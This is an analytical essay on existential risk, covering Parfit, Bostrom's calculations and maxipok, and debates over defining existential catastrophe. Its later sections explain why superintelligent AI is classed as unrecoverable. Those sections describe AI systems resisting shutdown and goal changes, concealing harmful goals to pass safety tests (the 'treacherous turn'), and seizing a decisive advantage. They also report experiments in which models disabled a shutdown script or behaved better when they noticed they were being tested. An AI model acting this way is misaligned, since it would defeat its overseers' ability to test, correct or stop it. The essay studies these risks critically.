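Most of the framing's moral force comes from a short passage that Bostrom quotes from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), by the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit asks readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Everyone agrees that each outcome is worse than the one before, and Parfit asks which difference is greater. He expects most people to choose the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he believes the difference between 99% and 100% is very much greater.

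With a world population of eight billion, a war that kills 99% of people would kill about 7.9 billion, and killing the survivors too would add another 80 million deaths. If only people now alive count, the first loss is 99 times as large, and most people are right to think it the greater one. Parfit thought the second loss was greater because he also counted the people who would have lived later. The Earth should remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If this whole possible history lasted a day, he wrote, what has happened so far would take up a fraction of a second. Killing the 80 million survivors would also prevent the lives of everyone who could have descended from them.

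Parfit's answer therefore depends on the survivors' chances of rebuilding. Bostrom was unsure of these in 2002. Industrial society has used up much of the coal, oil and ore that is easy to reach, and a primitive society might be unable to rebuild industry without them, although surviving records of how the technology worked would help. If the survivors had only an even chance of recovering, the war that kills 99% would destroy half the expected value of the future and the final 1% of deaths would destroy the other half, so the two losses would be about equal. Parfit's conclusion requires recovery to be likely, which he did not argue for in the passage.

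Torres (2015) similarly argued in *A New Typology of Risks* that a repressive world government that lasted forever could prevent worthwhile lives as effectively as killing everyone, so the step from peace to such a government might be as large as Parfit's last step. Nobody could recover from it and do better next time, which is also what Bostrom thought made extinction so hard to manage. Torres had first suggested keeping the term "existential risk" for extinction alone, but gave these similarities as reasons to include the worst survivable cases.

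### The value of a very small cut in risk

Bostrom turned Parfit's comparison into a calculation. If a billion people can live on Earth at once, and the planet stays habitable for a billion years, there is room for 10^18 years of human life. At roughly a hundred years each, that makes 10^16 lives, or ten million billion. He then considered a cut in existential risk of one millionth of one percentage point. A percentage point is 10^-2 and a millionth of it is 10^-8, so the expected gain is

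10^16 lives × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives.

Bostrom estimated that reducing existential risk by an amount far too small for anyone to measure would be worth as much as saving a hundred million people. He called this the most conservative of his estimates because it leaves out settlements in space and minds that run on computers.

His second calculation includes both, but it contains an arithmetic error. He starts from 10^52 possible lives, allows only a 1% chance that this figure is right, and cuts the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, which is 10^-20. Multiplying these gives 10^52 × 10^-2 × 10^-20, or 10^30 lives. The paper gives the result as a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10^20, which is too small by a factor of ten billion. The error does not weaken his conclusion, which would survive much larger ones, but it shows how poorly intuition catches mistakes in figures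 of this size.

Bostrom's calculation assumes that lives usually have positive value, that their values add up, and that it makes no difference when a life occurs or whether the person already exists. He said that these were simplifications, and philosophers dispute each of them. He also treated the whole billion years as the stake, although a later disaster could cut them short even if people avoided an earlier one. To use the calculation, someone also has to know that an action lowers the risk at all. Estimates of the total existential risk this century were typically 10 to 20%, and he admitted that these relied heavily on subjective judgement. A cut of 10^-8 is at least ten million times smaller than those estimates. A donor who claims to have achieved it could just as easily have raised the risk by the same amount, in which case the same calculation would give a hundred million expected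 deaths.

### Maxipok and maximin

Bostrom concluded from this reasoning that people acting out of concern for humanity in general should, as a rule of thumb, maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He called this rule maxipok and offered it as an aid to setting priorities. He did not claim that it always holds, and he accepted that there are moral ends besides preventing existential catastrophe.

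Maxipok sounds like maximin, a better-known rule that recommends the action with the best worst case, but the two give very different advice. Suppose a treaty would cut the chance of extinction this century from 10% to 5%. Maxipok favours the treaty because it makes survival more likely. Under maximin, only the worst case matters, and that is extinction with or without the treaty, so halving the probability makes no difference. Some risk of extinction always remains, if only from an exotic event in a distant galaxy that physicists cannot rule out, so Bostrom joked that a consistent follower of maximin should assume that the end is coming and start partying.

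*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an article from the research organisation Forethought, argues against maxipok while accepting its concern for the far future. In its main example, terrorists with advanced biological weapons have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove that danger, but it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and entrench more authoritarian control, making civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. If a good future is worth 100 and extinction 0, refusing the government has an expected value of 99 and accepting it 95. Following maxipok would still mean accepting the government, because a 5% loss is not drastic enough to count as an existential catastrophe.

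The example works because it includes a future somewhat worse than the best. *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes Bostrom as saying that the concept is most useful when the likely futures are either very good or very bad, and less useful when they are spread widely. If a civilisation that avoids catastrophe tends to end up close to the best possible future, a permanent loss of 5% will seldom arise. The article finds that tendency implausible, since the quality of a lasting dictatorship, for instance, could depend almost entirely on what the dictator wanted. In a discussion of *Against Maxipok*, a forum version of the same argument, one reader replied that critics should not confuse a useful rule of thumb with the stronger claim that nothing else matters, but admitted that Bostrom sometimes writes as though he believed the stronger claim. His own calculations encourage that claim, because a factor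 of 10^16 outweighs almost any other consideration.

### Five cases on the grid

Sorting actual cases is a fair test of whether the scheme is clear. The table applies the terms of 2013 to five of them.

| Case | Scope | Severity | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A world tyranny that lasts ten years | Global | Crushing for its victims, but humanity can recover | No |
| A permanent world tyranny | Pan-generational | Crushing | Yes: permanent stagnation or flawed realisation |
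| A nuclear war with survivors | Global, or pan-generational if civilisation never returns | Crushing | Only if the survivors never rebuild: permanent stagnation |
| A biased hiring system | Local | Endurable | No |
| A future run by machines without consciousness | Pan-generational | Crushing | Yes, if value requires consciousness: flawed realisation |

A temporary tyranny and a permanent one could look identical for their first ten years, with the same police, the same prisons and the same number of dead. A permanent tyranny that halts technological progress early causes permanent stagnation, while one that reaches technological maturity and wastes it is a flawed realisation. Bostrom suggested that constant surveillance and drugs acting on the brain might one day make such a regime impossible to overthrow.

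The hiring system is local because it affects a distinct group, the applicants it wrongly turns away. If most of the world's employers bought the same software, its scope would become global, but humanity could still recover. Applicants can complain, courts can award damages and employers can replace the program, so trial and error works roughly as it should. Bostrom insisted that "endurable" does not mean acceptable or unimportant, but anyone who set priorities by maxipok alone would give the hiring system no weight.

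In Bostrom's own example of a future run by machines, machine intelligence replaces biological intelligence and builds a rich, highly capable civilisation, but the machines have no experiences, so nobody is there to enjoy it. On his definition humanity has not died out, because the machines count as intelligent life that began on Earth. A visitor might see nothing wrong. Whether this is an existential catastrophe depends on a scientific question, whether the machines are conscious, and on a moral one, whether a world without consciousness can have value. The philosopher Hilary Greaves notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) that unconscious machines might go on to create great numbers of other beings who live well, in which case their takeover need not be an existential catastrophe.

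### What "potential" means and who decides

Except in the case of extinction, the definition depends on the word "potential", and Torres argued that facts cannot settle what it means. A transhumanist may think that humanity fulfils its potential by becoming posthuman, with ever more knowledge, wealth and efficiency, while an anarcho-primitivist may think that people will fulfil it by returning to hunting and gathering. Borderline cases of "intelligent life" raise the same problem. If a volcanic winter killed every human but spared the chimpanzees, some intelligent life would remain, and someone would have to judge whether it was the kind that the definition is meant to cover.

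Bostrom had already accepted part of this. He wrote that extinction and permanent stagnation have purely descriptive definitions, while flawed realisation and subsequent ruination require a value judgement. For stagnation, this seems too generous to his own scheme. A world of contented hunter-gatherers who never rebuilt industry would fit his description of permanent stagnation exactly, so it would count as an existential catastrophe even though a primitivist would consider it ideal. He did allow that an existential catastrophe need not be bad all things considered, but few people will expect that from the word "catastrophe".

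Torres also devised two stories to show that the existing definitions give wrong results. In one, humans evolve over millions of years into a wiser, kinder and more capable species. *Homo sapiens* has gone extinct, so anyone who equates existential risk with the extinction of our species must call this a disaster. In the other, scientists copy the mind of a religious extremist into a computer. The copies multiply, make themselves superintelligent, destroy humanity, settle the cosmos and live happily from then on. This doesn't seem to count as an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition, because intelligent life from Earth has survived and flourished.

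The first story is not a problem for Bostrom, who says in the 2013 paper that changing into another species might be very desirable. The second is harder for him, because he could call the extremists' civilisation a flawed realisation only by judging that their happiness and achievements are worth much less than they appear to be. Torres proposed defining existential risk by the fate of the present population or "any future population that we care about". This definition gives the expected verdict in both stories, but the verdict depends on who "we" are, since the extremists would care a great deal about their own descendants.

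Bostrom's best answer is that people can protect the ideal future without agreeing on what it is. Present ideas about value may be badly confused, so he recommends preserving humanity's ability to learn what is valuable and act on it. Extinction or an inescapable dictatorship would remove that ability. To show why haste is dangerous, he imagines a reliable genie that will grant humanity any future it asks for. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, they could choose badly and discover the mistake too late. This argument gives a transhumanist and a primitivist a shared reason to avoid irreversible choices. But it is less neutral than it seems, because he also wants later generations to have far greater technological power, which the primitivist would see as part of the problem.

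In the meantime, someone still has to judge which futures are dismal. Bostrom expects general agreement on the clear cases, such as a small, miserable population in a wrecked ecosystem that fails to use the technology it has. The people who study the subject end up judging the less clear cases, and *Democratising Risk* describes their field as still relatively small after a decade of considerable growth. A few hundred specialists can reasonably estimate the chance of an asteroid impact for everyone, but their training doesn't give them similar authority to decide what humanity should become.

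### How anyone could know that a loss is permanent

The word "permanent" causes a different problem. Torres thought it too strong, because a disaster that crippled civilisation for a billion years would not be existential if people then recovered. The word also seems to mean that no one could identify an existential catastrophe until the end of time.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord, who both worked at Bostrom's institute, imagined two regimes. In the first, a totalitarian government takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent rebellion. It rules for thousands of years, until a supervolcano kills everyone. Under an extinction-only definition, the eruption is the catastrophe, even though humanity lost nearly everything when the government took power. Bostrom's definition works well for this case, but less well for the second regime, which people have a slight chance of escaping. If they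 do escape, calling the takeover an existential catastrophe sounds wrong because the loss was not permanent, but so does refusing to call it one, because people should have tried to prevent it for exactly the same reasons as the first.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord concluded that humanity's potential is a matter of degree, so they defined an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. The expected value of the future is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a free future is worth 100, life under a repressive regime is worth 0, and people have a 10% chance of escaping the regime once it takes over. The takeover lowers expected value from 100 to 10, which is an existential catastrophe. If the chance of escape then disappears, expected value falls from 10 to 0, which is another. If the people do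 escape, it rises from 10 to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord called a gain of this size an "existential eucatastrophe", after J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale, and the chance of one "existential hope".

Greaves reached nearly the same conclusion eight years later by asking what else "potential" could mean. If it means the best future that is still possible, almost nothing reduces it, because even people under a lasting tyranny could still be rescued, however improbably. It might instead mean how well things would go if humanity acted as wisely as it could. But lasting tyrannies are frightening because people in them do not act wisely, so this reading excludes cases that the definition ought to include. She concluded that the workable meaning of "potential" is expected value.

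The change has drawbacks. Somebody must decide how much counts as a large fraction, and Greaves thinks either 90% or 50% would be reasonable. A regime with a 30% chance of being overthrown would cause an existential catastrophe at the 50% threshold but not at the 90% one. The definition can also include catastrophes that are not permanent. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates and tortures more people this century than would be expected to live after 2200. The sadist then dies, and life returns to normal. Expected value has fallen as much as it would in an extinction, although humanity's prospects from 2200 onwards are intact. She suggests that it may be worth adding back a condition of permanence to exclude such cases.

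Expected value also depends on whose probabilities go into the calculation. In another of Greaves's examples, a dictatorship has secretly used advanced AI to make itself impossible to overthrow. People outside its inner circle organise a resistance and have good reason to hope. If the calculation uses their beliefs, expected value drops sharply when they learn the truth, so the discovery looks like the catastrophe. Greaves prefers to judge an event by the difference it makes rather than by what it reveals. On that test the takeover was the catastrophe, even though nobody in the resistance could have known it at the time.

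People can still act beforehand despite this uncertainty. Greaves points out that lowering the chance of a takeover that would probably be permanent lowers existential risk, even if only a truly permanent loss counts as an existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought the competing definitions would give the same result in most cases. The uncertainty is hardest on people already living under the regime, who have to decide whether rebellion is worth the sacrifice.

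## Why advanced AI was placed among the unrecoverable risks

In 2002 Bostrom ranked eleven kinds of sudden human extinction in rough order of probability and put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth. The deliberate misuse of self-copying nanomachines came first, nuclear war second, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody will turn off third. Engineered disease came fifth and asteroids tenth. He meant the order mainly as a starting point for discussion.

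Bostrom's entry on superintelligence was only a few lines long. It described a mistake that programmers might make, in which a machine asked to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. Twelve years later, in a passage of *Superintelligence* quoted in Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, he called the prospect of such machines "the most important and most daunting challenge humanity has ever faced". By then he was arguing that programmers would make a mistake of this kind unless they took great care, and that nobody could put it right afterwards.

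### The argument in five premises

Bostrom did not write the argument out formally, so his readers reconstructed it. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) reduced the central chapter of *Superintelligence* to three theses, about an AI's goals, behaviour and power. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, took the conclusion to be that an intelligence explosion is a serious possibility and that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of one. Dividing the argument further gives five premises, and a critic can deny any one of them without denying the others.

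- Independence: almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.
- Shared sub-goals: most final goals give an intelligent system reasons to gather resources, keep itself running and keep its goals as they are.
- Concealment: a system with harmful goals may behave well until it is strong enough not to need to.
- Decisive advantage: the first superintelligence could get so far ahead of everyone else that it could take control of the world.
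- Fixed goals: after that, nobody could change what it was trying to do.

The independence of intelligence and goals, together with the sub-goals that most goals share, is enough to make a system dangerous. People are made of atoms that a machine could use for something else, and they depend on land, energy and food that it could also use. As in the paperclip story, such a machine could kill people without hating them. If it concealed its goals, the danger would be harder to notice in time.

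None of this makes the harm permanent. Suppose a bank runs a trading program with a badly chosen goal, and the program hides its losses until it has wrecked a stock exchange. The damage could be enormous, but the bank's engineers can still delete the program, regulators can close the market for a week, and other banks can write better software. The harm becomes impossible to undo only if the program is also stronger than all of these people together and stays that way. Classing AI as an unrecoverable risk depends on assuming that it would have this decisive advantage and that its goals would stay fixed.

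### Whether intelligence brings good goals with it

Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that intelligence and goals are independent, which he called the "orthogonality thesis". By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding the means to an end. A system could have a great deal of that skill and use it only to count the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom argued that many people expect a very intelligent being to be wise, and therefore kind, because they know only human minds, which are all much alike.

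Bostrom borrowed an example from Parfit to show how little this definition assumes. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way unless they fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thought the man irrational, but Bostrom needed only the claim that the man may still be very good at planning. Even if moral truths exist and a fully rational being would act on them, a superintelligence might lack that part of rationality and be no worse at getting what it wants.

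Bostrom allowed a few exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system could not hold a complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wanted to be unintelligent would not stay intelligent for long. These exceptions are minor, and the thesis is hard to deny as a claim about which minds are possible.

Knowing which minds are possible doesn't help much in predicting which ones engineers will build. A critic can accept the thesis and still expect AI systems to acquire decent goals along with their competence, because the systems learn both from people. A program that learns to drive by copying careful drivers will probably pick up some of their caution as well as their steering. Bostrom himself thought that a computer copy of a human brain might inherit the original's motives.

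He replied that a goal such as counting sand would be easier to build into a machine than anything like human values, and that a machine can understand what people want without having the same goals. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from the book, developers give an AI the goal of making their project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being useful, so it answers questions well and earns money. As it becomes more capable, it discovers that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. By then it understands the sponsor more fully, but its goal was never quite what anyone meant.

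The example shows that competence does not guarantee good goals, which is enough to support the claim that the two are independent. It is weaker evidence that bad goals are likely, because it assumes that developers write down a goal and the machine then pursues it to the extreme, which is different from learning by example. Some critics missed even the simpler point that competence does not guarantee good goals. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a blog post from May 2015, cites an expert who saw little danger because "smart computers won't create their own goals". But Bostrom was worried about machines that faithfully keep the goals their makers gave them.

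### Why very different goals lead to similar behaviour

Bostrom thought that some of a superintelligence's behaviour was predictable even if it could want almost anything, because certain things are useful for nearly every purpose. Omohundro had made the same observation in 2008 and called the tendencies to pursue such things "drives". Bostrom found the word misleading, since most people file a tax return every year without feeling any urge to. They do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other plans.

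The same reasoning applies to self-preservation. A system with a goal that extends into the future can usually do more for that goal if it is still running, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it places no value on its own existence. It has a similar reason to protect its goals. Suppose a machine that makes paperclips learns that its engineers plan to change its goal to making staples. The change would defeat its current goal, because the machine would then make no paperclips. Bostrom thought that protecting goals was more basic than survival for software, because software can copy itself and need not mind which copy continues.

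He added greater intelligence, better technology and more resources to the list. Resources matter most for the danger to people, because an AI could plausibly make the Earth uninhabitable without targeting anyone, for example by covering the planet with solar panels.

Bostrom stated this premise as a tendency and listed cases in which an agent would change its own goals. It might, for instance, come to value keeping promises for its own sake in order to win a partner's trust. The strength of the tendency also depends on the goal. A system that only has to finish a calculation in the next five minutes has little reason to secure its survival for a century. Engineers could therefore reduce the danger by building systems with modest, short-lived goals, provided they knew how and their competitors did the same.

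### Why passing a safety test might mean little

An obvious answer to these concerns is to test an AI before releasing it, so that a machine that starts hoarding resources in a laboratory will not reach the market. Philosophical Disquisitions treats this as the natural reply of people who build real systems, such as the makers of self-driving cars, who test their software at length before selling it to the public.

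Bostrom described a scenario in which automated vehicles and weapons become safer over several decades as they become more intelligent. Accidents happen, but investigators blame the machines' poor judgement, and better machines have fewer accidents. People conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. A team then builds a general AI, tests it in a sealed environment, and releases it after seeing its behaviour improve as its intelligence grows. Once the AI is strong enough, it stops cooperating and pursues its own goal. Bostrom called this change the "treacherous turn".

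The reasoning behind the story is that a test may not distinguish AIs with good goals from AIs with bad ones. If 99% of AIs with good goals would pass, and 99% of those with bad goals would also pass because they understand that passing gets them out of the laboratory, then a pass doesn't change the odds that an AI's goals are good. An AI could also turn dangerous without having planned to. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI means to please its sponsor throughout, and becomes dangerous only when it thinks of doing so by implanting electrodes in his brain. Bostrom also described an AI that fails in a reassuring way and lets its engineers shut it down, so that they will trust a successor with a similar goal.

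Philosophical Disquisitions found the story plausible but pointed out that if good behaviour is never evidence of good goals, no amount of testing could show that an AI is safe, and a dangerous one might already exist and be waiting to act. The blog expected Bostrom, who usually weighs evidence carefully, to agree that a long record of harmless behaviour should lower the estimated risk, but the chapter contains no such qualification.

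A better reply to Bostrom may be that deception is a skill, and machines should be bad at it at first. Testers would then have a period in which AIs with bad goals tried to hide them and failed. David McAllester, a computer scientist quoted by Slate Star Codex, expected the early stages of general AI to be safe and to provide an excellent test bed for making later ones friendly. Bostrom's story requires people to waste that period, which they do by seeing each failure as a lack of intelligence and making the AIs more intelligent. The outcome depends on how long the period lasts and whether anyone is looking for deception, neither of which follows from the nature of intelligence.

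### Decisive advantage and the speed of takeoff

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the world completely. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, describes how one AI project might gain such a lead. In past technological races, the leader was typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next competitor. If AI took thirty years to go from human level to superintelligence, a rival one year behind would remain close. If it took a week, the leader would reach superintelligence long before that rival reached human level.

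This climb from roughly human ability to superintelligence is known as the takeoff. Bostrom thought that its speed would depend on the effort going into improving the system, divided by how hard further improvement is:

rate of improvement = effort ÷ difficulty.

At first, human engineers supply the effort to improve the AI. Past a "crossover" point, the AI supplies most of it, so each gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next one. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and the difficulty of further improvement stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. If difficulty rises in proportion too, the two increases cancel out and intelligence grows at a constant pace. The speed of growth depends on which case is closer to the truth, and in 2014 nobody had measured effort or difficulty for a machine that could improve itself.

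*Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of the book in the journal Futures, collected three doubts about a fast takeoff. Hanson, the economist who had debated Yudkowsky, thought that intelligence was just a name for being good at many mental tasks through many separate abilities. If so, there is no single place to improve it, and no obvious way for one project to outpace the rest of the world. Katja Grace, who ran the reading group, had looked for evidence that more spending on a technology makes it improve faster, and found surprisingly little. If effort matters less than the formula implies, the effort a machine adds would also matter less.

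The deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio suspected that machine intelligence might reach a limit, because some problems become exponentially more complex as they grow. He noted that whales and elephants have bigger brains than people but are not superintelligent. He thought computers might end up about as clever as humans, with much quicker access to knowledge. He called this an informed guess, as he said any answer to the question would be.

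In a guest passage for the reading group, the researcher Paul Christiano raised a different objection, that new technologies usually spread because their owners earn more by selling them than by hoarding them. He calculated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the world. Even that would give it the equivalent of only ten trillion dollars, a modest share of world output. He considered such a jump conceivable but unlikely.

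Another member of the group replied that an AI would not have to outproduce everyone, because it could steal or gain control of a few armies. Christiano thought it more plausible that governments would seize the assets of a company that had become too rich. He also expected AI to be better suited to business than to war, at least at first, because war requires soldiers and equipment.

Readers also looked for historical precedents. One pointed to Cortés and Pizarro, who each defeated an empire with a few hundred men. Others replied that these victories depended heavily on smallpox and large numbers of local allies. Years later, Daniel Kokotajlo added that an AI could find human allies too, and that its takeover might look from outside like a war between human factions. The comparison shows that a small force can conquer a large society, but the Spaniards did not have to develop their advantage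 in secret under the watch of the people they conquered, as an AI might have to.

According to *Superintelligence 8*, the reading group's next post, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to the more basic assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. A prisoner, for example, can be brilliant and still be unable to leave. Bostrom answered that a superintelligence would probably persuade somebody to let it out, because "human beings are not secure systems".

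These objections weaken the claim that the world would get no chance to respond to a badly designed system, but not the claim that such a system would be dangerous. KatjaGrace noted that AI systems could together outperform all of humanity and still not act as one, because different owners would be using them for different ends. In that world a harmful system would face police, competitors and other AIs. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that a very fast and surprising jump in ability would produce a decisive advantage, so the two differed chiefly over how likely such a jump was. Slate Star Codex likewise concluded that disagreement among AI researchers about when to act depended largely on whether they expected a "hard takeoff", meaning progress too fast for people to deal with problems as they arise.

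Brundage still thought the book succeeded in demolishing the "null hypothesis" that people could go on ignoring superintelligence, and he considered its advice on designing safe systems useful even if no single AI ever became dominant. He was less sure that this work was "the essential task of our age", as Bostrom had written. His verdict seems fair on the evidence of 2015. A possible catastrophe is worth studying even if the arguments for a fast takeoff are inconclusive, but calling that work the most important task requires some estimate of how probable a fast takeoff is. A slow takeoff could also end badly, since people might lose control gradually.

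### How the harm becomes permanent

According to the Oxford Martin School's official description of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), humans' one advantage over the machines is that they make the first move. Bostrom feared that they might not get another. In *Reason*'s summary of his argument, an AI will resist changes to its final goals once it is operating, so its makers have only one chance to choose the right ones. They might confine it to a box, as in Yudkowsky's game, but Bostrom expected confinement to fail eventually. The alternative was to give it goals that it could safely pursue outside the box.

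Harm from an AI system is final only when the system both resists correction and is too powerful for anyone to force a change. Engineers can delete a weak system even if it resists, and they can correct a powerful one if it doesn't.

A decisive advantage also removes one of the best reasons Bostrom gave for an AI to change its own goals. An agent may adopt new goals to reassure trading partners or satisfy others who care about what it values, but a superintelligence with no rivals does not need anyone's trust. It might still revise its goals for internal reasons, such as saving the space a complicated goal takes up, but nothing suggests that such a change would help people.

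A remaining weakness of the argument is that it depends on the AI having a clearly defined goal that it can recognise and protect. Bostrom observed that people often let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know precisely what their values are. If a learning machine were equally unclear about its own goals, it might not keep them fixed for long. The loss to people living under it could still be permanent, because its goals would be no more likely to drift towards human interests than away from them.

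### What would be left to rebuild

AI differs from other large threats most clearly in what survivors would face after a catastrophe. A nuclear war might leave them living in Stone Age conditions, perhaps for good, and Bostrom thought such a population might be no more resistant to extinction than any other species. But the missiles would be gone, and the smoke would clear. The survivors would still face hunger, cold and fallout, but none of these would adapt to their efforts as an advanced AI might.

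An engineered pandemic could leave factories, libraries and farmland intact. As a warning, Bostrom cited Australian researchers who had accidentally made a strain of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. A similar human disease would be horrifying, and a terrorist could release a second one. But a virus does not seek out survivors, and once they are immune or sufficiently isolated, they can rebuild with what remains.

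Humanity has the best odds against asteroids. By Bostrom's figures, an object at least a kilometre across hits the Earth about once every half a million years, and it would probably have to be three to ten kilometres across to cause human extinction. With enough warning, a rocket carrying a nuclear bomb might divert it. An asteroid that did get through would strike only once, and the dust it raised would then begin to settle.

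A hostile superintelligence would remain a threat to any survivors after it took over. If 10,000 people survived either a pandemic or an AI takeover, they would need seeds, clean water and luck, but after a takeover they would also have to rebuild with land and energy that the AI was already using. Their rebuilding would threaten its plans, giving it the same reason to stop them that it had to take over. The New Yorker's profile of Bostrom described his fears as evolutionary, because humanity would be facing a smarter competitor. Such a competitor could respond to the survivors' efforts and prevent their recovery, so their number would matter much less than after a pandemic.

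An AI takeover could be unrecoverable because the regime might last indefinitely, which makes it more like a permanent tyranny than an asteroid strike. In 2002, Bostrom suggested that a small group controlling the first superintelligence could impose its own values on the world. Human tyrannies can end when the ruler dies or quarrels with his generals. One reason to expect an AI regime to last longer is that software can copy itself.

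This comparison explains how AI could top Bostrom's list without being the most probable catastrophe. To use invented figures, if the chance of a nuclear war this century is 10%, and one such war in fifty would end civilisation for good, the existential risk from nuclear war is 0.2%. If the chance of an AI takeover is only 1%, but nine takeovers in ten would be permanent, the risk from AI is 0.9%. Different guesses would reverse the order, and some of Bostrom's own colleagues thought nuclear war the greater threat, since nuclear arsenals already existed and superintelligence did not.

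AI could also affect several other risks on the list. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that a mind far above the human level might rapidly perfect designs for nanotechnology, the danger he then ranked first. Depending on how well it was designed, a superintelligence could create that danger or help people defend against it. Anyone who accepted his argument about AI therefore had a reason to work on AI first, even if some other technology worried them just as much.

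### What experiments on AI models have added

By 2025, researchers could test parts of the argument on language models. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) reports that a capable model trained to write code with hidden security flaws then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. This supports the claim that intelligence and values are independent, since a little extra training changed the model's apparent values without making it stupid. It also suggests that values spread from one task to another, so the effects of good training might spread too.

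The evidence on shared sub-goals is more mixed. The non-profit Palisade Research reported in 2025 that some models disabled a shutdown script so they could finish a set of mathematics problems. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined the same set-up and blamed unclear instructions. When they told the models plainly that shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared.

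The evidence for concealment is firmer. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI found that models sometimes recognised that they were being tested and behaved better as a result. Good test results are therefore less reassuring than they look, as Bostrom had warned. But the researchers discovered this partly by reading the models' written reasoning, a source of evidence missing from his story of the treacherous turn. None of these experiments tested decisive advantage, because the developers could always switch the model off.

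## The engineering view: making AI systems robust and beneficial

On the engineering view, safety is part of building AI well, whatever the size of the possible harm. An engineer can want a system that does what its makers meant without accepting the several contested premises Bostrom needed to show that a badly designed AI could do permanent harm. In January 2015, many of the best-known people in AI signed a letter supporting this view, including several who played down the danger from superintelligence.

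### The Puerto Rico conference and the open letter

The Future of Life Institute held its first conference in Puerto Rico from 2 to 4 January 2015. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from CRASSH, a humanities centre at Cambridge, describes it as a private meeting of AI leaders and researchers from other disciplines. The institute organised it with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), and Tallinn paid for it. The institute drafted an open letter, circulated it to attendees, and published it about a week later.

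The Future of Life Institute's four-paragraph letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), recommended more research on making AI robust and beneficial, and summed up the aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It mentioned an end to disease and poverty as possible benefits. It referred to the dangers only as "potential pitfalls" and named none, although some of the signatories feared human extinction.

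Max Tegmark circulated the letter to find common ground between signatories who disagreed about the risks of AI. Some, such as Nick Bostrom, thought superintelligence was a serious existential risk. Others, such as Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought one-sided press coverage of the risks was damaging the field's reputation. Both men signed, but one of them would probably have refused if the letter had focused on extinction or dismissed it.

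CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) had more than 70 signatories on 11 January, including all three founders of the AI company DeepMind, the president of the main American association of AI researchers, Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun also signed. By the time AI Magazine reprinted the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), nearly 7,000 people had signed, and the total has since passed 11,000. These totals don't measure how many researchers worried about superintelligence, because someone worried only about unreliable software could also sign.

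Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, reported that Musk, who had signed the letter, gave 10 million dollars on 15 January for research of the kind it recommended. The Future of Life Institute, which was founded to reduce threats to humanity, administered the money. That July it awarded about 7 million dollars to 37 projects, on subjects from teaching machines what people prefer to keeping weapons under human control. This research also made sense to people who did not believe in the threats that the institute was founded to reduce. The programme also supported Paul Christiano, who had argued with Bostrom's readers about takeoff, while he was co-writing the best-known technical paper of the period.

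### Short-term and long-term research

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) gave the details in a longer document with the same title as the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. They began with short-term research on jobs, inequality, privacy, autonomous weapons and the law. If self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual deaths on American roads, they wrote, the makers might receive 20,000 lawsuits instead of 20,000 thank-you notes.

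"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" divided the technical work into four parts. Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validity means checking that a system that meets its specification doesn't behave in unwanted ways. Security means protecting the system from tampering by outsiders. Control means being able to fix a faulty system after it has started running.

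The difference between verification and validity matters most for later arguments about AI. A proof that a system is correct has the form

if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ.

A system can be harmful even if a proof of this kind is flawless. The assumptions φ may be false in the real world, as when a car designed for dry roads drives on ice. Or the requirements ψ may misstate what people want. Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook had given the example of a robot vacuum cleaner required to clean up as much dirt as possible. The robot can satisfy ψ perfectly by emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt forever. The designer should have asked for a clean floor. No proof could have revealed this mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check a requirement against.

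For the long term, Russell and colleagues went through the same four parts for systems that surpass people at most mental tasks. Verification becomes harder if a machine can rewrite itself, since Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out the obvious way for a formal system to verify another that is equally powerful. Control becomes harder because of the tendency towards self-preservation that Omohundro and Bostrom had described. The document calls a system that does not resist correction "corrigible" and recommends research on how to build one.

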